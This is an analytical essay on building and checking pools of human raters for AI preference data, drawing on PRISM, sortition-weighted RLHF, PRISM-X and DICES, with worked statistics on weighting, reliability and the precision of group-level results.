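Both surveys measured attitudes rather than choices between responses, so they don't show how far preference labels from Prolific would differ from the public's. The labels might differ on refusals, for example. PRISM's raters scored responses containing a refusal about 9 points lower on the 100-point scale, after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, formatting and a few stock phrases. People who see little danger in AI may well be less patient with a chatbot that refuses. A developer who trained on these scores would want to know whether the public dislikes refusals as much as Prolific's users do.

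Since no pool can match the population on everything, it makes sense to start with the attributes that divide raters most. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model, Mistral's Magistral Medium, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Some of these differences are noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Still, the results suggest that PRISM's shortage of older raters is more serious than an equally large error in ethnicity would be. The study did not compare groups by education or income, so those could matter more than age.

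Values are the hardest thing to match because a census does not record them. Good national surveys cover some related subjects, such as religion and party support, and a builder can take targets from those. But there is no population figure for most of the values that PRISM's raters described in their own words.

### PRISM's welfare experiment

Kirk and colleagues also used PRISM to test how much the choice of raters affects a wider population that has to use the chatbot those raters select. Ideally they would have trained a new model on each group's feedback, but that was beyond the project's scope, so they had each group pick its favourite from the 21 existing models in the dataset.

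The researchers compared seven ways of choosing the people who select the model. Four drew at random from the whole US sample, taking 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. The other three drew 100 people from a single group: men, White people, or people aged 45 and over. In each draw, the model with the highest average rating won. The researchers then measured how well that model suited four populations: the whole US sample, people who were not male, people who were not White, and people under 45. They repeated the draws many times to see how often each method led to a good or bad choice.

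They measured "welfare", their word for how well a model suits a population, by the model's average rating and by the proportion of conversations including the model in which people rated it highest in the opening turn.

Smaller groups were more likely to select a worse model. A larger draw from the same population appeared at least as likely to reach any given level of welfare, which economists call first-order stochastic dominance. This is probably because small groups give each model few raters, so a mediocre one can win by luck. The average PRISM rater scored only 14 of the 21 models, so a draw of 10 people gives about 6 raters for each model, and a draw of 100 gives about 63. In a related analysis, even random groups of 100 could not reliably separate the top ten models.

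Leaving people out of the choice of model tended to make them worse off. Models chosen by 100 men suited the US sample as a whole less well than models chosen by 100 people from the full sample. More surprisingly, models chosen by 100 White people suited the whole sample better than those chosen by 100 representative people, but they suited non-White people less well. Most of the sample was White, so a model that White raters liked could raise average satisfaction while serving everyone else less well. A developer who looked only at that average would conclude that the all-White panel was better.

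No way of choosing the panel could have satisfied everyone. Even the US sample's best model on the second measure won only 45 per cent of the opening turns in which it appeared, usually against three other models. That is well above the 25 per cent expected by chance, but people still preferred another model more than half the time. Its share would have been lower if it had faced all 20 rivals at once.

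The UK sample gave similar results, and so did a version in which the researchers estimated the missing ratings. The experiment has two main weaknesses. The samples were small, so the groups may have differed in ways that had nothing to do with gender, ethnicity or age. Raters also picked their own topics, so men and women may have chosen different models because they asked about different things rather than because their tastes differed.

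PRISM also doesn't show whether the same losses appear when developers train models on a group's feedback. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives some evidence that training passes group differences on to models. Its 1,095 American and German raters scored responses for qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness, and models fine-tuned on different groups' ratings behaved differently. This makes PRISM's result a more plausible guide to training, though different behaviour doesn't necessarily mean lower welfare.

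### Correcting the pool afterwards

A builder whose pool has the wrong proportions can weight the raters. The weight for each group is its share of the population divided by its share of the pool:

w = population share / pool share

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two groups each make up half the population, but group A supplies two-thirds of the raters and group B one-third. Each rater from A gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75, and each rater from B gets 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so a builder can get the same effect by including every label from B twice.

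Counting B's labels twice does not add any new people, so weighting makes the results less precise. Survey researchers express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted raters who would give an equally precise average. The standard formula is Kish's:

effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With 200 raters from A and 100 from B, the weights add up to 150 + 150 = 300. Their squares add up to 112.5 + 225 = 337.5. The effective size is 300² / 337.5, or about 267, so the correction reduces the effective size by about 33 raters. The loss grows quickly when a group is very scarce.

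| Pool of 300 | Population | Weights | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 from A, 100 from B | 50% A, 50% B | 0.75 and 1.5 | 267 |
| 285 under 65, 15 aged 65 or over | 80% and 20% | 0.84 and 4.0 | 204 |
| 200 majority, 100 minority | 98% and 2% | 1.47 and 0.06 | 208 |

In the second row, 15 older raters represent a fifth of the population, and each counts almost five times as much as a younger one, so two with unusual views can skew the estimate. The last row is the boosted pool from earlier. Its builder accepted the loss deliberately, and can still use all 100 minority raters without that loss when studying the minority alone. The formula is a rule of thumb for an average over the whole pool. It should be applied to raters rather than labels, because 50 labels from one person don't represent 50 people.

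Eckman and colleagues tested weighting in a simulation with 3,000 tweets and two equally common types of people, one quicker to call a tweet offensive. They trained classifiers on labels from balanced pools, unbalanced pools, and unbalanced pools corrected by weighting. Unbalanced pools worsened calibration, which is how closely the model's probabilities matched the share of people who found a tweet offensive. This effect grew as the difference between the two types increased, and weighting repaired it. Accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts also fell as the difference increased, but it was similar for all the pools, so it could not be used to tell which ones were unbalanced. For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, weighting gave no clear improvement except on the tweets that divided people most.

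Calibration matters a good deal for a reward model because the Bradley-Terry formula turns the share of people who prefer one response to another into a difference in reward. A team that checks only how often its reward model picks the majority's favourite could miss damage to calibration.

The simulation was favourable to weighting because the scarce raters it counted twice were, by design, typical of their type. Real raters aged 65 or over on a crowdwork platform may be unlike most people of that age, and giving them a weight of 4 magnifies the effect of that difference. Weighting also can't correct for a group with no raters, since the formula would divide by zero.

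### Selecting raters by lot

Sortition means choosing people by lottery to make a public decision, as in citizens' assemblies. The lottery usually has quotas so that the people chosen resemble the public. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied sortition to PRISM's existing raters and trained models on the result.

The target population was US adults. Quotas covered ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and each category's share could be up to a tenth above or below its target. The largest possible panel under these quotas had 145 of the 1,394 raters with usable preference data. Many panels of that size met the quotas, so an algorithm called LEXIMIN set the probability of drawing each one. It maximizes the chance of selection for the rater least likely to be chosen, then for the next least likely,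 and so on. Raters with the same quota attributes always have the same chance.

The researchers used this lottery in two ways. For the Hard Panel, they drew one panel and trained only on its members' labels. For the Soft Panel, they kept everyone's labels and weighted each rater by their chance of selection, so a rater with a 40 per cent chance counted four times as much as one with 10 per cent. They proved that Soft Panel training has the same objective as the average over all the panels the lottery could draw, because a rater's expected contribution to a random panel is proportional to their chance of being on it.

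They trained Llama models of three sizes with DPO on preferences from the Hard Panel, the Soft Panel, all raters without weights, or PRISM's own rebalanced US sample of 230. They judged the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in all, and then ranked the models' answers to each question five times.

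The order was the same at all three sizes. The Hard Panel came first, followed by the US sample, the Soft Panel, all raters, and finally the untrained starting model. These were the win rates for the largest model, which had 8 billion parameters:

| Comparison | Share of rankings won |
|---|---|
| Hard Panel against all raters | 61.8% |
| Hard Panel against the US sample | 57.6% |
| Soft Panel against all raters | 52.0% |

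A Hard Panel with a tenth of the raters produced a better model than the whole pool did, but the Soft Panel's result is a reason to be cautious about attributing the improvement to demographic balance. The Soft Panel's objective is the average of all possible Hard Panels, so if balance were the cause, the Soft Panel should have done about as well as a typical Hard Panel. Instead it barely beat the unweighted pool. Even that small gain may not be due to the quotas, because Soft Panel training also gave prolific raters no extra influence, unlike the unweighted training.

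The result may be due to luck, since Sana and colleagues drew only one panel. It may also be due to repetition. All the models were trained for the same number of steps, but the Hard Panel had 5,737 pairs of responses and the full pool had 57,750, so the Hard Panel model saw each pair about 20 times on average and the full-pool model about twice. The US sample was also small, and it also beat both large datasets. The researchers retrained the two small-data models for fewer steps, to match how much training had changed the other models, and the ranking stayed the same. But the Hard Panel model still saw each pair more than 12 times. The comparison did not include the obvious control, a model trained on 145 raters drawn without quotas.

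It is also somewhat unclear whom the panel represented. It resembled US adults on seven attributes, but most of its 145 members lived outside the US. Only 56 came from PRISM's US study, and 27 came from its UK study. The model trained on the panel still matched the American principles better than the model trained on the US sample did. Perhaps demographics matter more than country, or perhaps GPT-5.2's scores reflected something other than American values. Human judges and several more panels would help settle which. Sana and colleagues themselves describe quotas as imperfect proxies for values.

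### Being sampled and having a say

Some critics would say that recruiting a representative pool misses the point, because a developer can pay the raters for an hour and then do whatever it likes with their answers. Kirk and colleagues make this objection to their own work, calling participation in PRISM "thin" because the people who supply feedback don't usually share in the profits it helps to create. In their view, "effective participation requires being asked and being heard", and a dataset can only ensure that people are asked.

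Coyne considers a related objection, that raters cannot have real authority over a developer that writes their instructions, decides how to combine their answers and can dismiss them. Coyne replies that organisations often create bodies that constrain their creators. A government can set up an independent agency, choose its remit and then leave it alone. Similarly, a developer could choose the questions and the voting rule, recruit a random or representative group and treat its verdicts as more than advice. The raters would then act as a kind of "mini-legislature", with authority based on how they were selected and on the developer's consent to be bound.

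The reply shows that raters could have a say, but not that they usually do. For its InstructGPT models, OpenAI preferred raters who agreed with its researchers at least 75 per cent of the time. This fit its stated goal of aligning the models with the researchers' own preferences. The same filter would defeat the purpose of a representative pool by removing people for disagreeing. Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents its raters as independent while keeping control, so that blame for a harmful response seems to fall partly on the public.

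By this standard, the raters in the sortition study had no authority. They gave their labels in 2023, and Sana and colleagues later selected the panel from the stored data. Its members never learned that they were representing US adults, and most did not live in the US. They also never met, whereas members of a citizens' assembly hear evidence and argue before they decide. People may answer differently after a discussion than they do alone at a screen.

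Representative sampling is still useful. In the welfare experiment, people did worse when others chose for them, and a developer can act on that finding without claiming that its raters hold any power. To claim public authority for a model, the developer would have to do more than recruit a well-balanced pool. Before collecting any labels, it would have to announce which decisions the labels will settle and how it will count them. It would then have to report every case in which it overrules the result.

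## Checking whether self-reports can be trusted

A carefully recruited pool is only useful if the profiles accurately describe the raters. Most of a profile is unverified answers from people the builder pays to finish the survey. Whether those answers can be trusted depends on four questions, and each needs its own check.

| Question | Example of a failure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer true? | A rater claims a religion they don't have | Compare it with an earlier answer or another record |
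| Is it stable? | A rater answers differently a month later | Ask again without showing the first answer |
| Does it mean the same to everyone? | Two raters want "truth" but disagree about which response is truthful | Have all raters judge the same example |
| Does it match what the rater does? | A rater asks for short answers and picks long ones | Compare the answer with that rater's labels |

An answer can pass some of these checks and fail others. A rater who lies about their age may give the same false answer every time, and an honest rater may give different answers because they changed their mind.

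### False answers and rare groups

People give false answers because they click the wrong box, misread the question, rush, or want to qualify for a study that pays. A low error rate does little harm to figures for large groups but can ruin those for small ones.

Suppose 2 per cent of a pool of 10,000 people belong to a religious minority, and 5 per cent of both members and non-members answer the membership question wrongly. Of the 200 members, 190 say they belong, and so do 490 of the 9,800 non-members. So 490 of the 680 people who claim membership, or 72 per cent, are not members. The table shows how this share changes with the size of the group.

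| Real size of the group | False claims if 5% answer wrongly | False claims if 1% answer wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 20% | 17% | 4% |
| 10% | 32% | 8% |
| 2% | 72% | 33% |

False members also hide real differences. If 80 per cent of the real minority and 50 per cent of everyone else prefer response A, the true gap is 30 points. But among the 680 people who claim to belong, 58 per cent prefer A, so the builder sees a gap of only 8 points and may conclude that the minority hardly differs.

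Mistakes distort the small group more in this example than in most real surveys, because every non-member who answers wrongly is added to that group. With ten answer options, the mistakes would spread across several groups. PRISM's 31 Muslim raters are about 2 per cent of its pool. If 5 per cent of the others had wrongly claimed to be Muslim, there would have been about 73 false claims, more than twice the 31 recorded. Such errors must therefore have been rarer than 5 per cent in PRISM, perhaps because raters typed their religion and few people type the wrong one by accident.

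Asking the question twice, some time apart, removes most accidental errors. If the mistakes are independent and the builder counts only people who claim membership both times, about 205 of the 680 remain, and 12 per cent of those claims are false. This also excludes about 20 of the 200 real members, who answer wrongly at least once. But someone who lied to get into a study will probably lie the same way again. To guard against lying, the builder can use answers collected before people know which one will get them into a paid study, as recruitment platforms can do when someone signs up.

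Platform records can be wrong too. Kirk and colleagues suggest that outdated or incorrect Prolific details are one reason some of PRISM's raters came from countries where the team had run no study. A mismatch between the record and the survey doesn't show which is correct, so it makes sense to store both answers and flag the conflict.

Some raters don't read the questions. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,410 people through the survey company Qualtrics for up to five sessions of moral choices. Each session included two questions that checked whether people were paying attention, and 183 people (13 per cent) failed at least one. Since a person could face ten of these checks, some of the 183 were probably careful people who lapsed once.

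Identical answers are a weaker warning sign. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM and found that 33 of 1,396 raters gave the same importance rating to all seven traits studied. These raters may have been careless, or they may have thought all seven mattered equally.

### Answers written by AI

PRISM's survey discouraged raters from having a language model write their answers. That request was easier to rely on in 2023 than it is now. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original raters in September 2025. The share of them who used language models daily had risen from 5.3 per cent in 2023 to 32.3 per cent.

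A chatbot may help someone who writes poor English describe their values more accurately. But AI use makes self-reports less trustworthy when the model supplies the opinions or an AI agent fills in the whole survey.

PRISM-X gives some idea of that damage, because the researchers used GPT-4o to simulate each returning rater. They gave it the rater's demographics, self-description and instructions to an AI, then asked it to rank four conversations that the rater had held with different models. It picked the rater's favourite 40.1 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. But estimates of the four models' overall popularity based on its rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with those based on human rankings.

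If answers like these got into a preference dataset, many individual records would be wrong even though the averages looked right. A builder who checked only the averages would miss the errors, and individual records are the reason for collecting profiles.

The simulated users also resembled one another more than real people do, and when they held the conversations themselves, a model's position on the screen influenced their choices much more. A builder can therefore look for near-identical texts from different accounts and for choices that follow screen position. These signs will probably fade as models improve. Attention checks help little because they catch people who skip the text, and a model reads all of it.

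Making AI help less tempting may work better. Raters could answer in their own language or by voice, and they could be paid in full even if they say they used a chatbot. The builder could also interview a small sample by video and compare their answers with those of the other raters.

### PRISM's raters two years later

At the end of the PRISM-X session, 530 raters saw the instructions they had written for an AI about 22 months earlier. Asked whether the old text still represented their preferences, 488 (92 per cent) agreed or strongly agreed that it did. The researchers then asked all 530 to edit the text until it reflected their current preferences, and 248 (46.8 per cent) changed something. At least 206 of those 248 had just agreed that the text still represented their preferences, since only 42 raters had not.

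Some of these changes only corrected spelling or grammar. Others added exceptions, dropped a rule or set new limits on the AI's role. Raters who edited their text inserted, deleted or replaced 121 characters on average. That is roughly 20 words, or about half of a typical text, though Kirk and colleagues describe the edits as small. Character count is also a poor measure of how much an opinion changed, since adding the word "not" takes four keystrokes and can reverse an instruction.

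The 92 per cent figure is weaker evidence of stability than it appears. Raters can easily agree with their own words, partly because people like to seem consistent and partly because leaving the text alone is the quickest way to finish. Many raters also asked for things that hardly anyone opposes, such as accuracy and politeness. Showing some raters a stranger's text would have been a useful control. If 80 per cent had said that the stranger's text represented their preferences, 92 per cent for their own text would be weak evidence that their preferences were stable.

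Answering afresh is a harder test, because raters have to state their preferences without a reminder. But it can err in the opposite direction and make stable raters look changeable, because someone who wrote about privacy in 2023 and doesn't mention it in 2025 may still care about it. A builder could combine the two methods by having raters write a new answer first, then showing them the old one and asking about any differences.

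PRISM-X also compared the topics in the old and new texts. Of 20 groups of topics, only the desire for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2 to 49.8 per cent of raters. More than half the new texts were unchanged copies of the old ones, so the comparison was bound to show much stability. The one increase could have occurred because the raters had just spent most of an hour judging, among other things, how personalised four models felt.

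Experience with AI was much less stable. Seventy-six per cent of the returning raters used language models more often than before, and the share who called themselves "very familiar" with them rose from 25.3 to 49.4 per cent. A builder who reuses old profiles should at least ask about experience again.

### Retesting choices and questionnaires

The standard measure of stability is the retest correlation. The same people answer the same questions on two dates, and the researcher correlates the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that people kept their positions relative to one another, while 0 means that the first score does not help predict the second.

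Researchers often report internal consistency instead, because it needs only one session. It measures how closely answers to related statements correlate, usually with Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1. *The immorality of too much money*, which used the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 20 countries, reports an alpha for the care statements of 0.86 in Argentina and 0.88 in Belgium. The purity statements were less consistent, at 0.68 in both countries. But a high alpha doesn't show that a person's score will stay stable over time. Someone who watched a distressing news report that morning might agree strongly with all six care statements, then agree less strongly with all of them a month later.

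Keswani and colleagues tested whether people's moral choices stayed the same. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, based on eight facts such as waiting time and number of dependent children. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions within two weeks, on average 6 to 20 per cent of answers to a repeated choice differed from the person's most common answer. Twenty per cent is a lot of instability, since someone who tossed a coin each time would differ from their own most common answer in about 34 to 38 per cent of cases.

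People's choices were more consistent when nearly every fact favoured the same patient than when the facts favoured different patients. Some people came to rely on fewer facts over time, while others seemed to vary at random. Developers should care about this difference because a considered change of mind deserves respect, unlike a lapse of attention.

It takes three rounds of questions to separate real change from noise. Suppose raters take a values questionnaire in January, a week later, and again the next January. If the correlation with the first round is 0.7 both after a week and after a year, the answers are noisy but the raters' values have not changed. If it falls from 0.7 after a week to 0.5 after a year, their values have probably changed as well.

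A builder doesn't need to retest everyone. With 200 raters, a measured correlation of 0.7 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.76. With 50, the interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.82, which is too wide to tell a good question from a mediocre one.

### One word with several meanings

A rater's answer can be true and stable and still mislead, because the reader takes it to mean something the rater did not. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examined all 1,500 sets of instructions that PRISM's raters wrote for an AI. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 729 raters (49 per cent). Every other value was requested by less than a quarter of raters.

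Most of these raters used only words such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who said more had different ideas of truth:

- Some wanted every side of a question, so that they could decide for themselves.
- Some wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts.
- A smaller group mentioned science, peer review or fact-checking.
- Others wanted unpopular facts and no "political correctness".

Suppose a user asks whether a low-fat diet prevents heart disease. Response A states what most experts think and cites them, while response B gives equal space to the experts and their critics. Two raters could both set the factuality slider to 95 but choose different responses, each believing they had picked the more truthful one.

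Requests for neutrality had the same problem. Many raters asked for an unbiased AI, but one wanted it free of a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and another wanted it free of a "woke/liberal" one. A model that satisfied the first rater could easily look biased to the second.

The 49 per cent figure depends on judgement. One researcher sorted all the texts by value, and a second independently sorted a tenth of them. Their agreement beyond chance was only moderate, at 0.49 out of 1. Some value categories were broad or ambiguous, and the two tended to disagree about the same ones, such as helpfulness and customisation.

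The best way to check what raters mean by a value is to have them all apply it to the same examples. If every rater picks the most truthful of the same three responses, the builder can see whether raters who value truthfulness equally also mean the same thing by it. PRISM's raters scored how factual their favourite responses were, but each rater scored different conversations, so their scores can't be used for this check.

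### Comparing scores between people and countries

Numbers on a scale have a similar problem, because some people avoid the ends and others use almost nothing else. Chen and colleagues adjusted for this by subtracting each rater's own average and dividing by the spread of that rater's scores. If one rater scores three traits 100, 80 and 60, and another scores them 70, 60 and 50, both end up with about 1.2, 0 and −1.2. Like subtracting the average alone, this adjustment removes any real difference in conviction. It can't be applied to the 33 raters who each gave the same score throughout, because their scores have no spread to divide by.

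Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that look good, is harder to remove. A rater who values honesty and one who wants to impress the researchers will both rate honesty highly. Making people choose between equally respectable traits also helps with this, since neither choice is embarrassing. For a sensitive question, a builder can also have half the raters answer under stronger guarantees of anonymity. If their average is clearly different, the other half were probably adjusting their answers to look good.

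Comparisons between countries require measurement invariance, which means that people with the same underlying conviction give the same answers whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually check first that the statements fall into the same clusters in each country, then that each statement is equally closely tied to its cluster, and finally that people with equal convictions give each statement the same average rating. Without the last check, a higher average in one country may only mean that the translation is easier to agree with.

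The first version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire often failed such tests. According to the review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, researchers could not reproduce its five-part structure in a study of 27 countries, and another study did not find invariance between Iran and the US. In *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, a short Dutch version did poorly among 1,496 students. The data supported fewer than five separate foundations, and men and women may have understood some statements differently.

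The second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2), which D3CODE used, performed better than the first across 19 countries, but each translation still needs its own test. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) describes a plan to test a German version on about 1,200 people.

D3CODE avoided translation by giving everyone the questionnaire in English. This restricted the pool to fluent English speakers, who may not be typical of people in countries like Vietnam or Brazil and may still understand "loyalty" in different ways.

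Comparing raters with others from their own country is safer, because any quirk that everyone there shares cancels out. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with the same raters. Someone who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive on a five-point scale. For purity, the increase was 0.05 points. Both effects were statistically significant, whereas differences between the countries' averages were not. Individual questionnaire scores are therefore connected with labels, but only weakly.

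### What PRISM's raters said and what they chose

Seven traits appeared both in PRISM's survey and in the questions after each conversation. Chen and colleagues give their average scores.

| Trait | Importance in the survey | Spread (standard deviation) | Importance for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | 14.3 | 82.6 |
| Factuality | 88.7 | 16.2 | 79.4 |
| Fluency | 86.8 | 16.2 | 82.6 |
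| Safety | 80.5 | 25.1 | 72.1 |
| Diversity of viewpoints | 76.0 | 19.8 | 66.0 |
| Creativity | 69.8 | 22.2 | 62.1 |
| Reflecting the rater's values | 54.2 | 26.3 | 67.0 |

Six traits mattered less in raters' choices than in the survey, while sharing the rater's values mattered more. Perhaps people don't expect to want a chatbot that shares their values until they talk to one about a subject they care about. But the two questions were worded differently, and raters could mark a trait as not applicable only after a conversation, so the averages are not strictly comparable.

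For profiles, it matters more whether the same raters scored high in both the survey and their conversations, and on the whole they did not. Kirk and colleagues averaged each PRISM rater's answers over all their conversations and found that these averages correlated only weakly with the rater's survey answers. By contrast, raters' scores for how well a response did on a trait correlated strongly with how much they said that trait had influenced them, except for safety.

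The researchers suggest several reasons for the weak link with the survey. People may struggle to describe their preferences in the abstract, or say what they think the researchers want to hear. Someone who cares about safety may find none of the responses safe, or never raise a subject where safety matters. Some may enjoy provoking a rude chatbot during an experiment even though they wouldn't want one at home.

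Raters can also care about a trait without using it to choose between responses. The scores PRISM's raters gave their favourite responses averaged 85 for safety, higher than for any other trait. But if the other responses were equally safe, safety could not have decided the choice, however much the raters valued it.

### How noise shrinks a correlation

Before looking for a psychological explanation, a builder should work out how much of the gap could be measurement error. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people rather than noise. Noise in either score weakens the correlation between them:

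observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

Suppose the true correlation between a stated value and a rater's behaviour is 0.5, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, and the measure of behaviour has a reliability of 0.6. The observed correlation will be 0.5 × √(0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.32, so the stated value will appear to explain about 10 per cent of the variation in behaviour instead of 25 per cent. A builder who didn't know about the measurement noise would underestimate how closely the two are connected.

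In PRISM, raters' answers after conversations were fairly reliable. Chen and colleagues split each rater's conversations into two random halves and compared how important the rater said each trait had been in one half with the other. The correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.76 across traits. An average over all of a rater's conversations uses twice as much data as either half, so its reliability is higher, about 0.71 to 0.86 after a standard correction. Part of this consistency arises because some people give high scores to everything. For raters' relative scores, the correlations between halves were only 0.29 to 0.54.

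Nobody knows how reliable the survey sliders are, because raters used them only once. But they would have to be extremely noisy to hide a strong correlation. If the true correlation were 0.8 and the conversation answers had a reliability of 0.8, the sliders' reliability would have to be below 0.1 to reduce the observed correlation to 0.2. Noise probably explains some, but not all, of the gap.

### Weighing the other explanations

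Restricted range could also plausibly explain the weak links for helpfulness, factuality and fluency, since survey scores for these bunched near the top. It is a less convincing explanation for the item on reflecting the rater's values, where scores were widely spread and Kirk and colleagues still did not report a strong link.

There is good evidence that what matters to raters changes with context, and a single importance score can't capture such changes. When raters could choose any subject for a conversation, 21 per cent of their answers about whether values had influenced their choice of response were "not applicable", compared with 5 per cent when they were told to base the conversation on their values. Raters also rewarded different things depending on the subject. For example, they disliked refusals less than usual when the subject was controversial.

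Chen and colleagues found a further explanation in how researchers measure behaviour. They tested whether raters who put more weight on a trait gave higher scores to responses that were strong in it. They tried three measures of each trait. The first was a simple property of the text, such as the density of numbers and names as a stand-in for factuality. The second combined 12 such properties. The third was the reputation of the model that wrote the response, based on how other raters had scored that model on the trait.

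| Measure of the trait | Extra points for each step in stated importance |
|---|---|
| One property of the text | 0.08 |
| Twelve properties combined | 0.42 |
| The model's reputation among other raters | 0.93 |

A step is one standard deviation of the rater's own importance scores, and the points are on PRISM's 100-point scale. The first figure is not statistically significant, but the other two are. A researcher who used only the first measure would therefore have concluded that people don't act on their stated preferences, although the same people's choices do reflect those preferences when other people's perceptions define the trait. The effect was also specific to the matching trait, since it disappeared when the researchers paired each stated preference with the reputation for a different one.

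The effect is still small. A response that was one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher, and the survey had not asked about length. Raters also saw longer responses as more factual. A rater who says that facts matter and then picks the longest answer may therefore be following their stated preference as they understand it.

Judging behaviour from one rater's record is especially unreliable. Chen and colleagues also estimated how much each person rewarded length, lists and other features, once from each half of that person's conversations. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. With that much noise, even a true correlation of 0.5 between a stated preference and a person's behaviour would show up as less than 0.1. Their models suggest that raters have lasting differences in taste, particularly about length, but about six conversations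 per person are far too few to measure each rater's tastes.

People are not perfectly consistent even within one sitting. PRISM-X raters ranked four models and scored them out of 100 after the same conversations, and the two methods gave the same favourite only 68.8 per cent of the time. When the two answers disagree, even an accurate profile can match at most one of them.

The gap between what PRISM's raters said they valued and what they chose probably comes mostly from asking about broad traits and then observing choices that depend on particular features of a response. The evidence does not suggest that the raters misdescribed themselves. Their comments after conversations support this explanation. Raters who asked for shorter answers in some conversations rewarded length less in others, including later ones. Raters' relative scores for the seven traits did not help predict how much they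 rewarded length. A builder with room for one more question would probably learn more by asking how long answers should be than by asking whether they should be helpful.

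## Measuring differences between groups of raters

Once the profiles look accurate, a builder can check whether the groups they describe choose differently by comparing the share of each group that prefers response A. This comparison is easy, but collecting labels that could reveal a difference is harder. Enough people from each group have to judge the same responses, and those responses have to differ in something the groups disagree about. Most datasets have too few raters per item, typically only three to five.

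### The design of DICES

DICES had far more raters per item. Aroyo and colleagues took conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer, and asked raters whether its last reply was safe. Raters judged single responses rather than choosing between two, but the same design would work for preference labels.

For the part called DICES-350, the researchers wanted 120 US raters, ten in each of 12 groups that combined three age bands with four ethnic categories (Asian, Black, Latine and White). They recruited 123 people, who all judged the same 350 conversations by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. The median time was two minutes per conversation, so all 350 would take a typical rater nearly 12 hours. The researchers removed 19 raters for low-quality work, which left 104.

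Every rater judged every conversation, so no group can look stricter just because it happened to see nastier ones. The large number of raters also lets researchers see how a whole group is divided over one conversation, instead of guessing from two or three members.

A rater's overall verdict counted as "unsafe" if they answered yes to at least one of the 16 questions. Of the verdicts, 33 per cent were "unsafe", just over 60 per cent "safe" and 6 per cent "unsure". In-house safety experts were stricter. They disagreed with the raters' majority on 34 per cent of the conversations, nearly always because they judged a conversation unsafe when the majority considered it safe.

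DICES-990 has more conversations but a less balanced group of raters. Its 173 raters came from India and the US, and each saw only some of the 990 conversations, so 60 to 70 people judged each conversation. It suits comparisons between the two countries but is of little use for comparing ethnic groups, because it included only 11 Black raters.

### How precise a group's result is

After the removals, DICES-350 had 22 Latine raters. If half of them call a conversation unsafe, the 95 per cent margin of error is

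1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 22) ≈ 0.21

or 21 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 29 to 71 per cent. The gap between two groups is less certain still, because both shares contain errors.

| Raters in each group | Margin for one group | Margin for the gap between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | ±44 points |
| 22 | ±21 points | ±30 points |
| 50 | ±14 points | ±20 points |
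| 100 | ±10 points | ±14 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±7 points |

These margins assume a random sample of each group, which DICES's paid contractors were not.

A gap between groups on a single conversation is therefore detectable in DICES only if it is large. In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70 per cent of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the 25 White raters. The gap is 34 points, with a margin of error of about 27, so the true gap could be anywhere from 7 to 60 points. Women were 6 points more likely than men to call the same conversation unsafe, and the oldest raters were 12 points more likely than the youngest, but both gaps are well within the margin of error.

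### Why more items don't replace more raters

Having the same 22 people judge more items is faster than recruiting new raters, but it helps only up to a point, because a group's average also depends on which people are in it. If the 22 happen to include several unusually strict raters, those raters will be strict on every item.

Davani and colleagues found that differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 per cent of the variation in D3CODE's offensiveness scores, compared with 2.9 per cent for differences between countries and 0.7 per cent for differences between regions. If the remaining 57 per cent or so averages out as each rater judges more items, but the individual part doesn't, the margin for a group's average score is as follows, in standard deviations of the scores.

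| Raters | Items each | Total labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 22 | ±0.41 |
| 22 | 40 | 880 | ±0.27 |
| 22 | 350 | 7,700 | ±0.26 |
| 100 | 40 | 4,000 | ±0.13 |

With 22 raters, increasing the number of items from 40 to 350 hardly makes the estimate more precise. A group of 100 raters gives an estimate twice as precise with about half as many labels. An analyst who treated the 7,700 labels from 22 raters on 350 items as coming from 7,700 separate people would report a margin of error more than ten times too small.

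Researchers still need a wider selection of items to tell whether a gap between groups extends to a whole subject, because a gap on one conversation might be specific to that conversation.

### Agreement within a group

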